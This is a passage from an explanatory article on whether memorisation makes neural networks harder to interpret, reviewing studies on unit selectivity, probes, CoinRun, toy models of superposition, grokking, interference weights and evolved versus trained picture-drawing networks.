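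It would be natural to assume that the networks that generalise better are also the ones whose units are easier to name. Morcos and colleagues tested something close to this with a score for class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit whose activation averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. High-scoring units appeal to people trying to interpret a network because they can be described simply, for example as a "cat unit".

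A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much it mattered. On MNIST, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the harm done by removing the unit. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so more selective units tended to matter less. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to losing units but also made the units less selective, and so harder to label by this measure.

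Removing units from a trained network is an imperfect test of whether it needs them, because the rest of the network adapted to their presence during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos that avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases selectivity made them perform worse.

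These results count against the idea that individual units become easier to interpret as a network memorises less. They fit better with superposition or some other form of shared representation, in which useful information is spread over many units. But Morcos and colleagues didn't measure selectivity for features such as edges or wheels, and a unit can be easy to describe without favouring any one class.

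Memorisation may also make it harder to carry an explanation from one network to another. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and four with random ones. They generated images that strongly activated each class in one network and checked how the others responded. The networks trained on true labels responded very similarly, even when their designs differed, whereas those trained on random labels responded differently even when only their starting weights differed. Part of this is expected, because random labels contain no pattern that would lead networks to classify new images the same way. Still, the result suggests that an explanation of how one memorising network treats new images may be of little use for understanding another.

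### General information inside memorising networks

A network trained on random labels still contains some general information. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) tested whether linear probes could read simple properties of an image from a network's activations. A linear probe is a separate model that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a layer's activations.

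Researchers trained one network on photographs of textures with true labels and another with entirely random labels, then probed both for 11 colour properties and six texture properties. For about half of these, including how much green or blue an image contained, the probes worked roughly as well on the network trained on random labels as on the one trained on true labels. For the rest, such as orange and contrast, they worked much worse on the random-label network. The probes worked far better on both networks than on an untrained one.

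In another experiment, Graziani and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers on MNIST and probed the layers for the area of the handwritten digit. The first layer represented area equally well no matter how many labels were random. Random labels interfered more with this representation in deeper layers. They concluded that early layers learn simple concepts even when the labels are arbitrary, and that deeper layers use these concepts to build the arbitrary mapping.

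*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports a similar split. Training a network on random labels first sometimes helped it to learn a new task, which suggests it had learned something of general use. Under other conditions it made the new task harder to learn, because the later layers had become too specialised. So even a network that has to memorise every label may be partly interpretable, and the deeper layers may account for most of the difficulty in interpreting it.

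More recent work has tried to recover correct classifications from networks trained on partly wrong labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) replaced some of the training labels at random and trained networks until most of the networks fitted nearly all the training labels. For each layer, they gathered the activations of all the training images with a given label and found the main directions in which those activations varied. They then assigned each new image the label whose directions lay closest to its activations. This probe used only the corrupted labels on which the network had been trained.

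The table compares each network's accuracy on new images with the probe's accuracy at its best layer. The percentages at the top are the shares of labels replaced, though a few replacements match the true label by chance.

| Network and data | Network, 20% | Probe, 20% | Network, 80% | Probe, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87% | 97% | 32% | 83% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 78% | 84% | 26% | 74% |
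| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 67% | 20% | 44% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28% | 38% | 3% | 5% |

Ketha and Ramaswamy concluded that memorising networks keep an ability to generalise that their outputs don't use. But their most striking results don't show that this ability comes from training, because their probe also beat the memorising networks when applied to untrained networks with random weights, except when few labels were corrupted. On MNIST with 80% corruption, the probe did no better on the trained network than on an untrained one.

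This is possible because the probe can average out the label noise by itself. If 80% of the labels on ten digits are random, about 28% of the images labelled "3" really are threes, and each other digit makes up about 8%. The true class is still the largest group, and images of the same digit look alike even after a random transformation.

Better evidence comes from a version in which the probe learned from the true labels after the network had trained on corrupted ones. In every network tested, at least one trained layer beat the untrained version. The probe reached 95% accuracy on MNIST even when the network had trained on completely random labels. Training on corrupted labels had therefore preserved the general structure of the images and even made it easier to extract. The figures may be slightly too high, because Ketha and Ramaswamy picked each best layer by its accuracy on the test images.

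They also ran the experiment in reverse, fitting a probe to false labels on networks trained on true ones. On CIFAR-100 the probe fitted many of the false labels, even though the network was never trained on them. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the network itself stored what the probe recovers. It also doesn't make the network readable in the usual sense, because it shows that information is present but not how the network uses it.

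### The CoinRun experiment

Random labels are an extreme way to force memorisation. Hilton and colleagues instead varied how many levels of the video game CoinRun a network could practise on, from 100 to 100,000, and left the task itself unchanged. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. The researchers also asked people to judge how readable the networks were, which none of the experiments above did.

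They trained two networks for each number of levels. In each network, they measured how activations in the third of five convolutional layers raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success. They grouped these effects into eight features, each displayed as highlighted regions of the screen. Two researchers then judged the features separately, without being told the number of levels.

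| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (two networks) | Interpretable features, first network (two raters) | Interpretable features, second network (two raters) | Average of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 53%, 9% | 15%, 4% | 20% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 23%, 9% | 14%, 6% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11%, 10% | 15%, 21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 26% | 24%, 45% | 35% |
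| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90%, 56% | 54%, 73% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91%, 70% | 96%, 78% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, and the gap between their performance on training and unseen levels shrank from about 37 points to almost nothing as the number of training levels grew. Readability ratings were low and noisy up to 1,000 training levels, even though the networks were getting better at unseen levels, then climbed steeply up to 30,000. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, the average rating rose by 17 points while performance on unseen levels rose by just over one.

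The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level had left to run. Its estimate of success rose smoothly towards the end, and its features focused on background objects that have no effect on the game. One would expect such features if the network recognised where it was in a familiar level.

Hilton and colleagues called their results "primarily illustrative" because of several weaknesses in their method. The raters' judgements were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, because memorisation made its estimates smoother. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it.

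The ratings may also have partly measured whether the network had learned the right things about the game, which would make a link with generalisation almost automatic. Raters judged both whether a feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the network's estimate made sense, and background objects weren't supposed to matter. A feature that reliably detected one background object could therefore score badly even if a person could easily say what it detected.

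The readable features did affect the network's behaviour. In a network trained on the full variety of levels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to remove the feature for saws. The share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. But making the saws invisible to the unedited network raised that share to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the researchers hadn't found.

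### Layers that stayed unreadable

The diversity hypothesis applies separately to each level of abstraction, as the CoinRun network illustrates. Even with many game levels, Hilton and colleagues found features much harder to interpret outside the third convolutional layer, which detected objects. The game randomises the layout of objects, but its visual patterns and rules hardly vary. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour arrangements, and the later ones of mixtures of objects that were hard to make sense of.

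This is consistent with the hypothesis, but it fits poorly with the claim that memorised examples cause most opacity. A network that completed over 99% of unseen levels had almost no generalisation gap, yet most of its convolutional layers were still hard to interpret. The network "memorised" the colour arrangements only in a loose sense, since the same ones appear in many levels. Leaving any one level out of training would barely change what it learned about them, so this wouldn't count as memorising particular training examples.

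Adding variety to the training images didn't always help either. Hilton and colleagues retrained the network with randomly generated graphics and with noise in the images, but when they tried to generate pictures showing what its neurons detect, they still got featureless clouds of colour. They suspected that the network could still rely on simple visual shortcuts, and suggested that what counts as diverse may depend on what the task requires.

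The network's design also mattered. Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve seemed to help more than any other design change tested, because it concentrated the object features in one layer instead of mixing them with less readable ones across several. Changing the architecture could therefore make the features easier to find without changing the data, which the memorisation explanation alone wouldn't predict.

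Hilton and colleagues left open whether the hypothesis holds outside CoinRun, and whether very large models might develop readable features even without diverse data. Since then, nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly in another domain, or with automated scoring instead of human raters. Researchers could do so by training several language models of the same size on equal amounts of more or less varied text, then scoring their features without knowing which model they came from.

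The closest recent work varies the training data for the interpretability tool rather than for the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments that varied the amount and selection of data used to train sparse autoencoders on three language models. Choosing more diverse data often improved automated interpretability scores, while random selection better preserved the original activations. The language models stayed the same throughout, so the higher scores came from changes in the autoencoders, not in what the models had learned.

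## Small networks whose internal workings are known

Nobody knew in advance which features a network trained on CoinRun should contain, so Hilton and colleagues had to rely on human judgement. Toy models avoid this problem because they are so small, and their tasks so simple, that researchers either choose the features themselves or can work out the whole algorithm after training. Researchers can then check whether a network is hard to interpret because of memorisation or for some other reason.

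### Overlapping features with unlimited data

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. Each number in the list represents one feature. It is often zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network is

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

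The input *x* has *n* features, the hidden layer *h* holds only *m* numbers, and *x*′ is the reconstruction. *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, counting errors more heavily for features the researchers marked as important.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 10%, it stored all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

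The pentagon works only because the network can filter out small errors. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so if every arrow has length 1 and one feature has the value 1 while the rest are 0, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the other two features read −0.81. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings but also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes the same general trade-off, in which the network suppresses rare, small interference but also shrinks the true values. Without ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

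Overfitting can't explain the overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of random inputs, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorise and no difference between training data and new data. They pointed out that superposition remains the best solution even with infinite data, as long as the features are sparse (rarely active).

In this first version, nothing makes a feature line up with a particular hidden number, so the results reveal little about neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron the network used represented a single feature. When each was active 5 to 8% of the time, eight features shared the five neurons, and all the neurons were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to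 one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. In another task, 40 neurons had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were rare enough, all 40 neurons became highly polysemantic, which shows that networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them.

So a network can be hard to read neuron by neuron without having overfitted or memorised anything. More data wouldn't help, because the cause is a shortage of neurons. Penalising the hidden activations during training removes superposition from these toy models, but makes their reconstructions worse. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a good way to change how much superposition a toy model has. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase, when all features are equally important, in which the arrows overlap but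 the network still drops some features.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated some of the main results. The toy networks are opaque only in a limited sense, because anyone who knows which arrow belongs to which feature can read them easily. Elhage and colleagues knew this because they had chosen the features, but nobody has a list matching arrows to features for a real network.

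### The same network with limited data

Henighan and colleagues trained almost the same network on a fixed number of examples, *T*. Each input had 10,000 features, and each feature was active 0.1% of the time, so a typical input contained about ten active features. They scaled every input to length 1, treated all features as equally important and gave the network just two hidden dimensions, so that they could plot everything on a plane:

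$$x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

They wanted to know whether the network used its two dimensions for features or for whole training examples. For each example *X*ᵢ, they calculated a dimensionality, which is roughly the share of a dimension that belongs to that example alone:

$$D_{X_i}=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here *h*ᵢ = *WX*ᵢ is the example's arrow in the hidden layer, and *ĥ*ᵢ is the same arrow rescaled to length 1. The sum runs over all the examples, including this one. If no other arrow overlaps with the example's arrow, the result is 1. If ten examples form a regular decagon with arrows of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the squared overlaps add up to 5, so each example gets 0.2 of a dimension. A regular polygon of *T* examples gives each one 2/*T*. The same formula works for features, with the columns of *W* (the features' arrows) in place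 of the examples' arrows.

With few training examples, the dimensionalities of the examples matched 2/*T* and their arrows formed a regular polygon, while the features' arrows were scattered messily. With 5,000 examples or more, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a simple shape.

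Test loss, the average error on new inputs, rose in this disordered middle and fell again once the pentagon appeared, a pattern called double descent. Over some range, more training data therefore made the network worse. Double descent often involves label noise, but there was none here because the right answer was always the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attributed the double descent to the fact that 10,000 features cannot fit into two dimensions. They also found it in networks with more hidden dimensions, and for some training sets a larger network did worse than a smaller one.

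Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, but in different places.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Examples stop forming a regular polygon | About 700 examples | About 100 examples |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss in between | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

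Neither Jermyn nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences, although Henighan's group suspected a mismatch in the training settings. A network that always outputs zero would have a loss of exactly 1, because every input has length 1. At its peak, the original networks' loss was only slightly higher than that, while Jermyn's was thousands of times higher. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with a tenth as many features and with several other changes to the set-up. The pattern seems robust, but the exact numbers aren't a reliable guide to other networks.

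Jermyn then varied how often features were active and found that general features appeared once the training data contained each feature about ten times. The network may need to see a feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the others. At 0.1% activity this takes about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 and 20,000 in the table. The rule held less closely for networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn also tested whether general features appear because weight decay eventually penalises storing every example too heavily. If so, a stronger penalty should have brought the change forward, but it did not.

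A network can also store both general features and individual examples. Jermyn took a training set of 30,000 examples, large enough for the network to learn general features, and repeated one example in it. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the network stored the repeated example in place of one of its five general features.

### Memorisation changes what the parts stand for

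These results suggest that memorised content can be readable. When a network was trained on a few examples, those examples formed a regular polygon when plotted, though a plot of the features alone would look disordered. With plenty of data, the features formed the simple shape instead. Memorisation changed the units in which the network was readable, from features to individual examples. The networks in between were the hardest to read because they were not clearly organised around either.

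However, a researcher can interpret the memorising network only with access to its training data. Methods that look for properties shared by many inputs would probably miss what its arrows represent. As with a lookup table, knowing that an arrow represents training example 17 also does little to help predict how the network will treat a new input.

Henighan and colleagues chose their set-up to produce the effect in an extreme form. Inputs with so few active features rarely overlap, which makes them unusually easy to store separately. The five features in the network with general features account for only 0.05% of the squared length of an average input, so even a perfect reconstruction of them would barely beat a network that always outputs zero. The experiment shows that a network can switch from storing examples to storing features, but here the switch barely improved its performance.

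### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, gives a clearer view of memorisation and generalisation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it using modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3). Their clock had 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

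Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as an angle, combines the two angles and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the total. For a clock with *P* hours, it uses angles of *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/*P* per hour, where *k* is a whole number called a frequency. The first layers represent the sines and cosines of the two inputs, and later ones combine them through two identities from school trigonometry:

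$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

The score for each possible answer *c* is then a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over a few frequencies *w*ₖ. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

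With only one frequency, the wrong answers 2 and 4 would score 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1. Adding a second frequency, such as *k* = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees, separates them from the right answer.

| Possible answer | Score from *k* = 1 | Score from *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
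| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The 113-hour network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula using only these accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency, and replacing them with that function raised the loss by just 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a neural network, because the network still worked after the researchers replaced parts of it with their own formulas.

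### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network, and they defined two measures to do so. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's scores, so it is low when the general algorithm works well by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it is low when memorised answers are enough.

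| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general algorithm thus grew gradually for thousands of passes while the network still did badly on new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from clock arithmetic to other mathematical groups. It describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general algorithm until the cleanup. During the cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the weights became sharply concentrated on a few frequencies.

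This supports the modest form of the claim about memorisation, because memorised content hid a rule that was already there, and the network became tidier when training removed that content. The generalisation gap can also be a poor guide to what a network has learned, since it was still large just before the cleanup, when much of the general algorithm had already formed.

But the network was still hard to understand after it lost the memorised content. It had almost no generalisation gap left, yet its weights were unlabelled grids of numbers, and finding the waves in them took a great deal of manual work. Someone who inspected them without thinking of sines and cosines might have concluded that they were meaningless. The two measures also required knowing the mechanism first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive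 such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

Researchers have since found related algorithms in other networks. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers solve modular addition with one of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", so researchers can't assume that every network trained on the task works the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same kind of periodic structure in diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

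### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

It is puzzling that the network changed at all after getting every training sum right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained this through the two quantities that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{error}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The error term keeps falling as the network gives right answers higher scores, so training pushes those scores up. The second term, weight decay, penalises large weights, where ‖θ‖ measures their overall size and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If a memorising circuit and a general circuit both get every training sum right, training can still reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking happens when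 the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. The memorising circuit has to store each added sum, while the general circuit can stay the same. Suppose that, to reach a certain score, the general circuit needs weights of total size 40 however many sums there are, and the memorising circuit needs 10 plus 1 for every 50 sums. The two are equally efficient at a critical size of 1,500 sums. The memorising circuit is more efficient with fewer sums than that, and the general circuit with more.

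Varma and colleagues tested this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. As they had predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores when the training set was larger, while the others didn't.

The theory also predicted behaviour that Varma and colleagues believed nobody had reported before. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. Below a critical subset size, accuracy on the other sums collapsed to almost zero, regardless of the strength of weight decay. They called this "ungrokking" and also found it on other tasks. When they trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, close to the critical size, at least six ended up with only partial accuracy on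 new sums, including one that reached 83%.

In ungrokking, Varma and colleagues caused a network to replace a general rule with memorised answers only by removing training examples. The amount of data can therefore determine whether the network contains a general rule to find, even when the task and the network stay the same. They didn't test whether people found the resulting networks harder to understand.

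In their theory, the critical size depends on the two circuits' relative efficiency, so changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move it. Jermyn's finding that stronger weight decay didn't make general features appear sooner may therefore be compatible with a competition over efficiency, though nobody appears to have tested this in the toy model of superposition.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, measured a threshold in how much of the task the training data must cover and compared it to the critical size. Those networks memorised only slightly before they generalised, so learning a rule doesn't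 always involve the long delay grokking is known for.

### A rule and wrong answers in the same neurons

In grokking, training eventually removes the memorised answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied networks that have to keep them. They took half of the sums on a 113-hour clock, replaced up to 80% of the answers with wrong ones, and trained two-layer networks on the result. Large networks could fit the wrong answers, and when the share of wrong answers was highest, they seemed not to have learned the rule.

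Liu and Lu then separated each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and deleted all but the strongest. Even when 80% of the answers in the training data were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, so the original network had learned the rule, but the memorised answers had masked it. A network built from the deleted frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums.

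A filter designed around the known solution could create some of the structure seen in the filtered results. This is less likely here because the trained weights closely followed a relation that the trigonometric solution requires but the filter didn't impose. The relation is between the starting points of each neuron's three waves (two for the inputs and one for the output).

Liu and Lu developed a method for dividing neurons into a general group and a memorising group without using any knowledge of the task. The general group did better on new sums than the whole network, but not nearly as well as the frequency filter. Most neurons seem to have contained parts of both the rule and the memorised content, which made the network harder to interpret. The researchers could remove almost all of the memorised content once they knew the right way to break up the weights, but for a task with no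 known solution they would have had only the neuron-by-neuron method.

Liu and Lu's results also suggest that networks do not always learn general patterns first. Early in training, their networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, the opposite of what Arpit and colleagues saw with images. Liu and Lu found the same early order on MNIST when they trained on all the examples at once instead of in small batches.

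### Meaningless connections without memorisation

In the toy models with unlimited data, the features had clear meanings even though the neurons didn't. The connections between features can also be confusing. In an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argued that superposition creates connections that serve no purpose.

In the earlier example, three features are stored in two neurons, with arrows 120 degrees apart. The network should pass each feature on unchanged, but multiplying out its weights gives a connection of 1 from each feature to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. The −0.5s exist only because the arrows have to share a plane, not because the features are opposites or rule each other out. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

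Researchers trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Of its 10,000 possible connections between features, only the 100 that link a feature to itself are useful. The rest are called interference weights. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful connections were strong in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They had seen similar patterns in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier study of a small language model, which suggests that interference weights also occur outside toy models.

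In that simple network, a researcher could remove most of the interference by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task. Some of its interference weights were as large as useful ones, so a researcher couldn't separate them by size alone. A better test is to remove each connection and see whether the network gets worse, but this is impractical for large models. Ten million features, fewer than Anthropic's tools already extract, have 100 trillion possible connections.

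The claim that many opaque parameters have no general meaning could be partly true for a reason unrelated to memorisation. Interference weights are noise, but they don't store anything about a training example, and they can appear in a network that has never seen the same example twice. They also differ between training runs, as the responses of Gu and Tresp's memorising networks did, so a disagreement between two networks isn't enough to show that either has memorised something. However, an interference weight results from combining many of the network's actual parameters rather than being one itself, and each of those parameters may also contribute to useful connections.

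Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model instead of its response to one input at a time, though they asked readers to treat their claims with low confidence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduced their toy model and tested a method that ranks connections by importance and removes the least important ones. Removing the right number improved the network's performance. This is encouraging, but the network's useful connections were already known.

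### From toy models to large ones

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of clear and polysemantic neurons to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, neurons become more polysemantic in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges. A toy model would predict this, although rarer features might also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

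Toy models leave out much of the complexity of real networks. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that in the original toy model each weight matters to only one circuit, which is very unlikely in a real network. Modular addition has a single exact rule, and Varma and colleagues' explanation assumes nothing between memorising examples and applying the rule. They noted that a language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and that these probably vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. A language model might therefore never go through a sudden cleanup.

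The proportions of memorised content, general features and interference in toy networks don't carry over to large models either. Researchers chose the number of examples, the rarity of the features and the share of wrong answers, and these choices strongly affected how much each toy network memorised. A large model could contain the three in any ratio. Henighan and colleagues said the most obvious open question was whether their account of memorisation applies to real models at all, and there seems to have been no direct follow-up.

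Toy models are better suited to exposing mistakes in the tools that researchers use on large models. One such tool is a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate part of the original using a few active features at a time. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes toy examples in which a transcoder calculates its answers differently from the network it is meant to explain. Researchers can see that the explanation is wrong because they know the toy model's real mechanism, but they might believe a similarly wrong explanation of a large model.

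## Networks that behave alike but differ in how readable they are

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still calculate it differently. If one is much easier to read than the other, neither test error nor the generalisation gap can explain the difference, because networks with identical outputs have the same test error and the same generalisation gap on the same data.

For example, here are two small networks that calculate the absolute value of *x*:

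$$y=k\,[\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=a\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+b\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$$

If *k*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, both networks have the same V-shaped graph. In the first, the single weight *k* sets the steepness of both arms, so raising it to 1.5 makes the V steeper but keeps it symmetrical. In the second, the arms are equally steep only because the separate weights *a* and *b* happen to be equal, so raising *a* alone to 1.5 makes the V lopsided.

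Comparing networks that behave alike rules out overfitting more clearly than it rules out memorisation. Feldman's memorisation score depends on what a training procedure would have produced without a given example. Two procedures could therefore produce identical networks even though only one relied on memorisation.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared pairs of networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates *x* and *y* and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Researchers can display a hidden neuron in the same way, by colouring pixels red where the neuron's activation is low and blue where it is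 high.

One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software made the next generation by altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors didn't need to have a particular picture in mind. The neurons could use unusual functions, such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve such as e^(−*x*²) has the same value, 0.78, at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so a single neuron of this kind can make everything computed from it symmetrical.

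Picbreeder's users had evolved a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks drew pictures that looked effectively identical, even though their hidden neurons looked different.

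The evolved network used only 24 hidden patterns. Most of the symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contained many more patterns, including fine ripples that looked nothing like a skull, and the two sides did not match until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing each side of the skull. It is entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps unrelated ones apart.

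The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke the symmetry. They chose the published examples to show each network at its best, and released the full set so that others could check their selection.

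The difference seems to come from how each network reached its solution, as the disorder explanation predicts. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, and later versions inherited it. Size can't explain the difference, because both networks had the same layout. A shortage of neurons can't explain it either, since the evolved network fitted the skull into that layout with patterns left over.

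Pictures of single neurons could make the trained network look messy even if it is tidy, because its concepts might lie along directions that combine several neurons, as they do in superposition. Kumar and colleagues also looked for the main directions of variation in the activations and moved the weights in random directions. They still found disorder in the trained network, while the evolved one kept producing meaningful variations.

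They also suggested that fractured, entangled circuitry may cause superposition in large models. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because superposition arose in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues simply as a way to fit more features into a small space.

### Is drawing a picture a form of memorisation?

Someone who favours the memorisation explanation could reply that the trained network had to memorise the skull because it was trained to match the colour of every pixel, whereas the evolved network reached the skull without any target colours. On this view, the patchwork is a result of memorisation.

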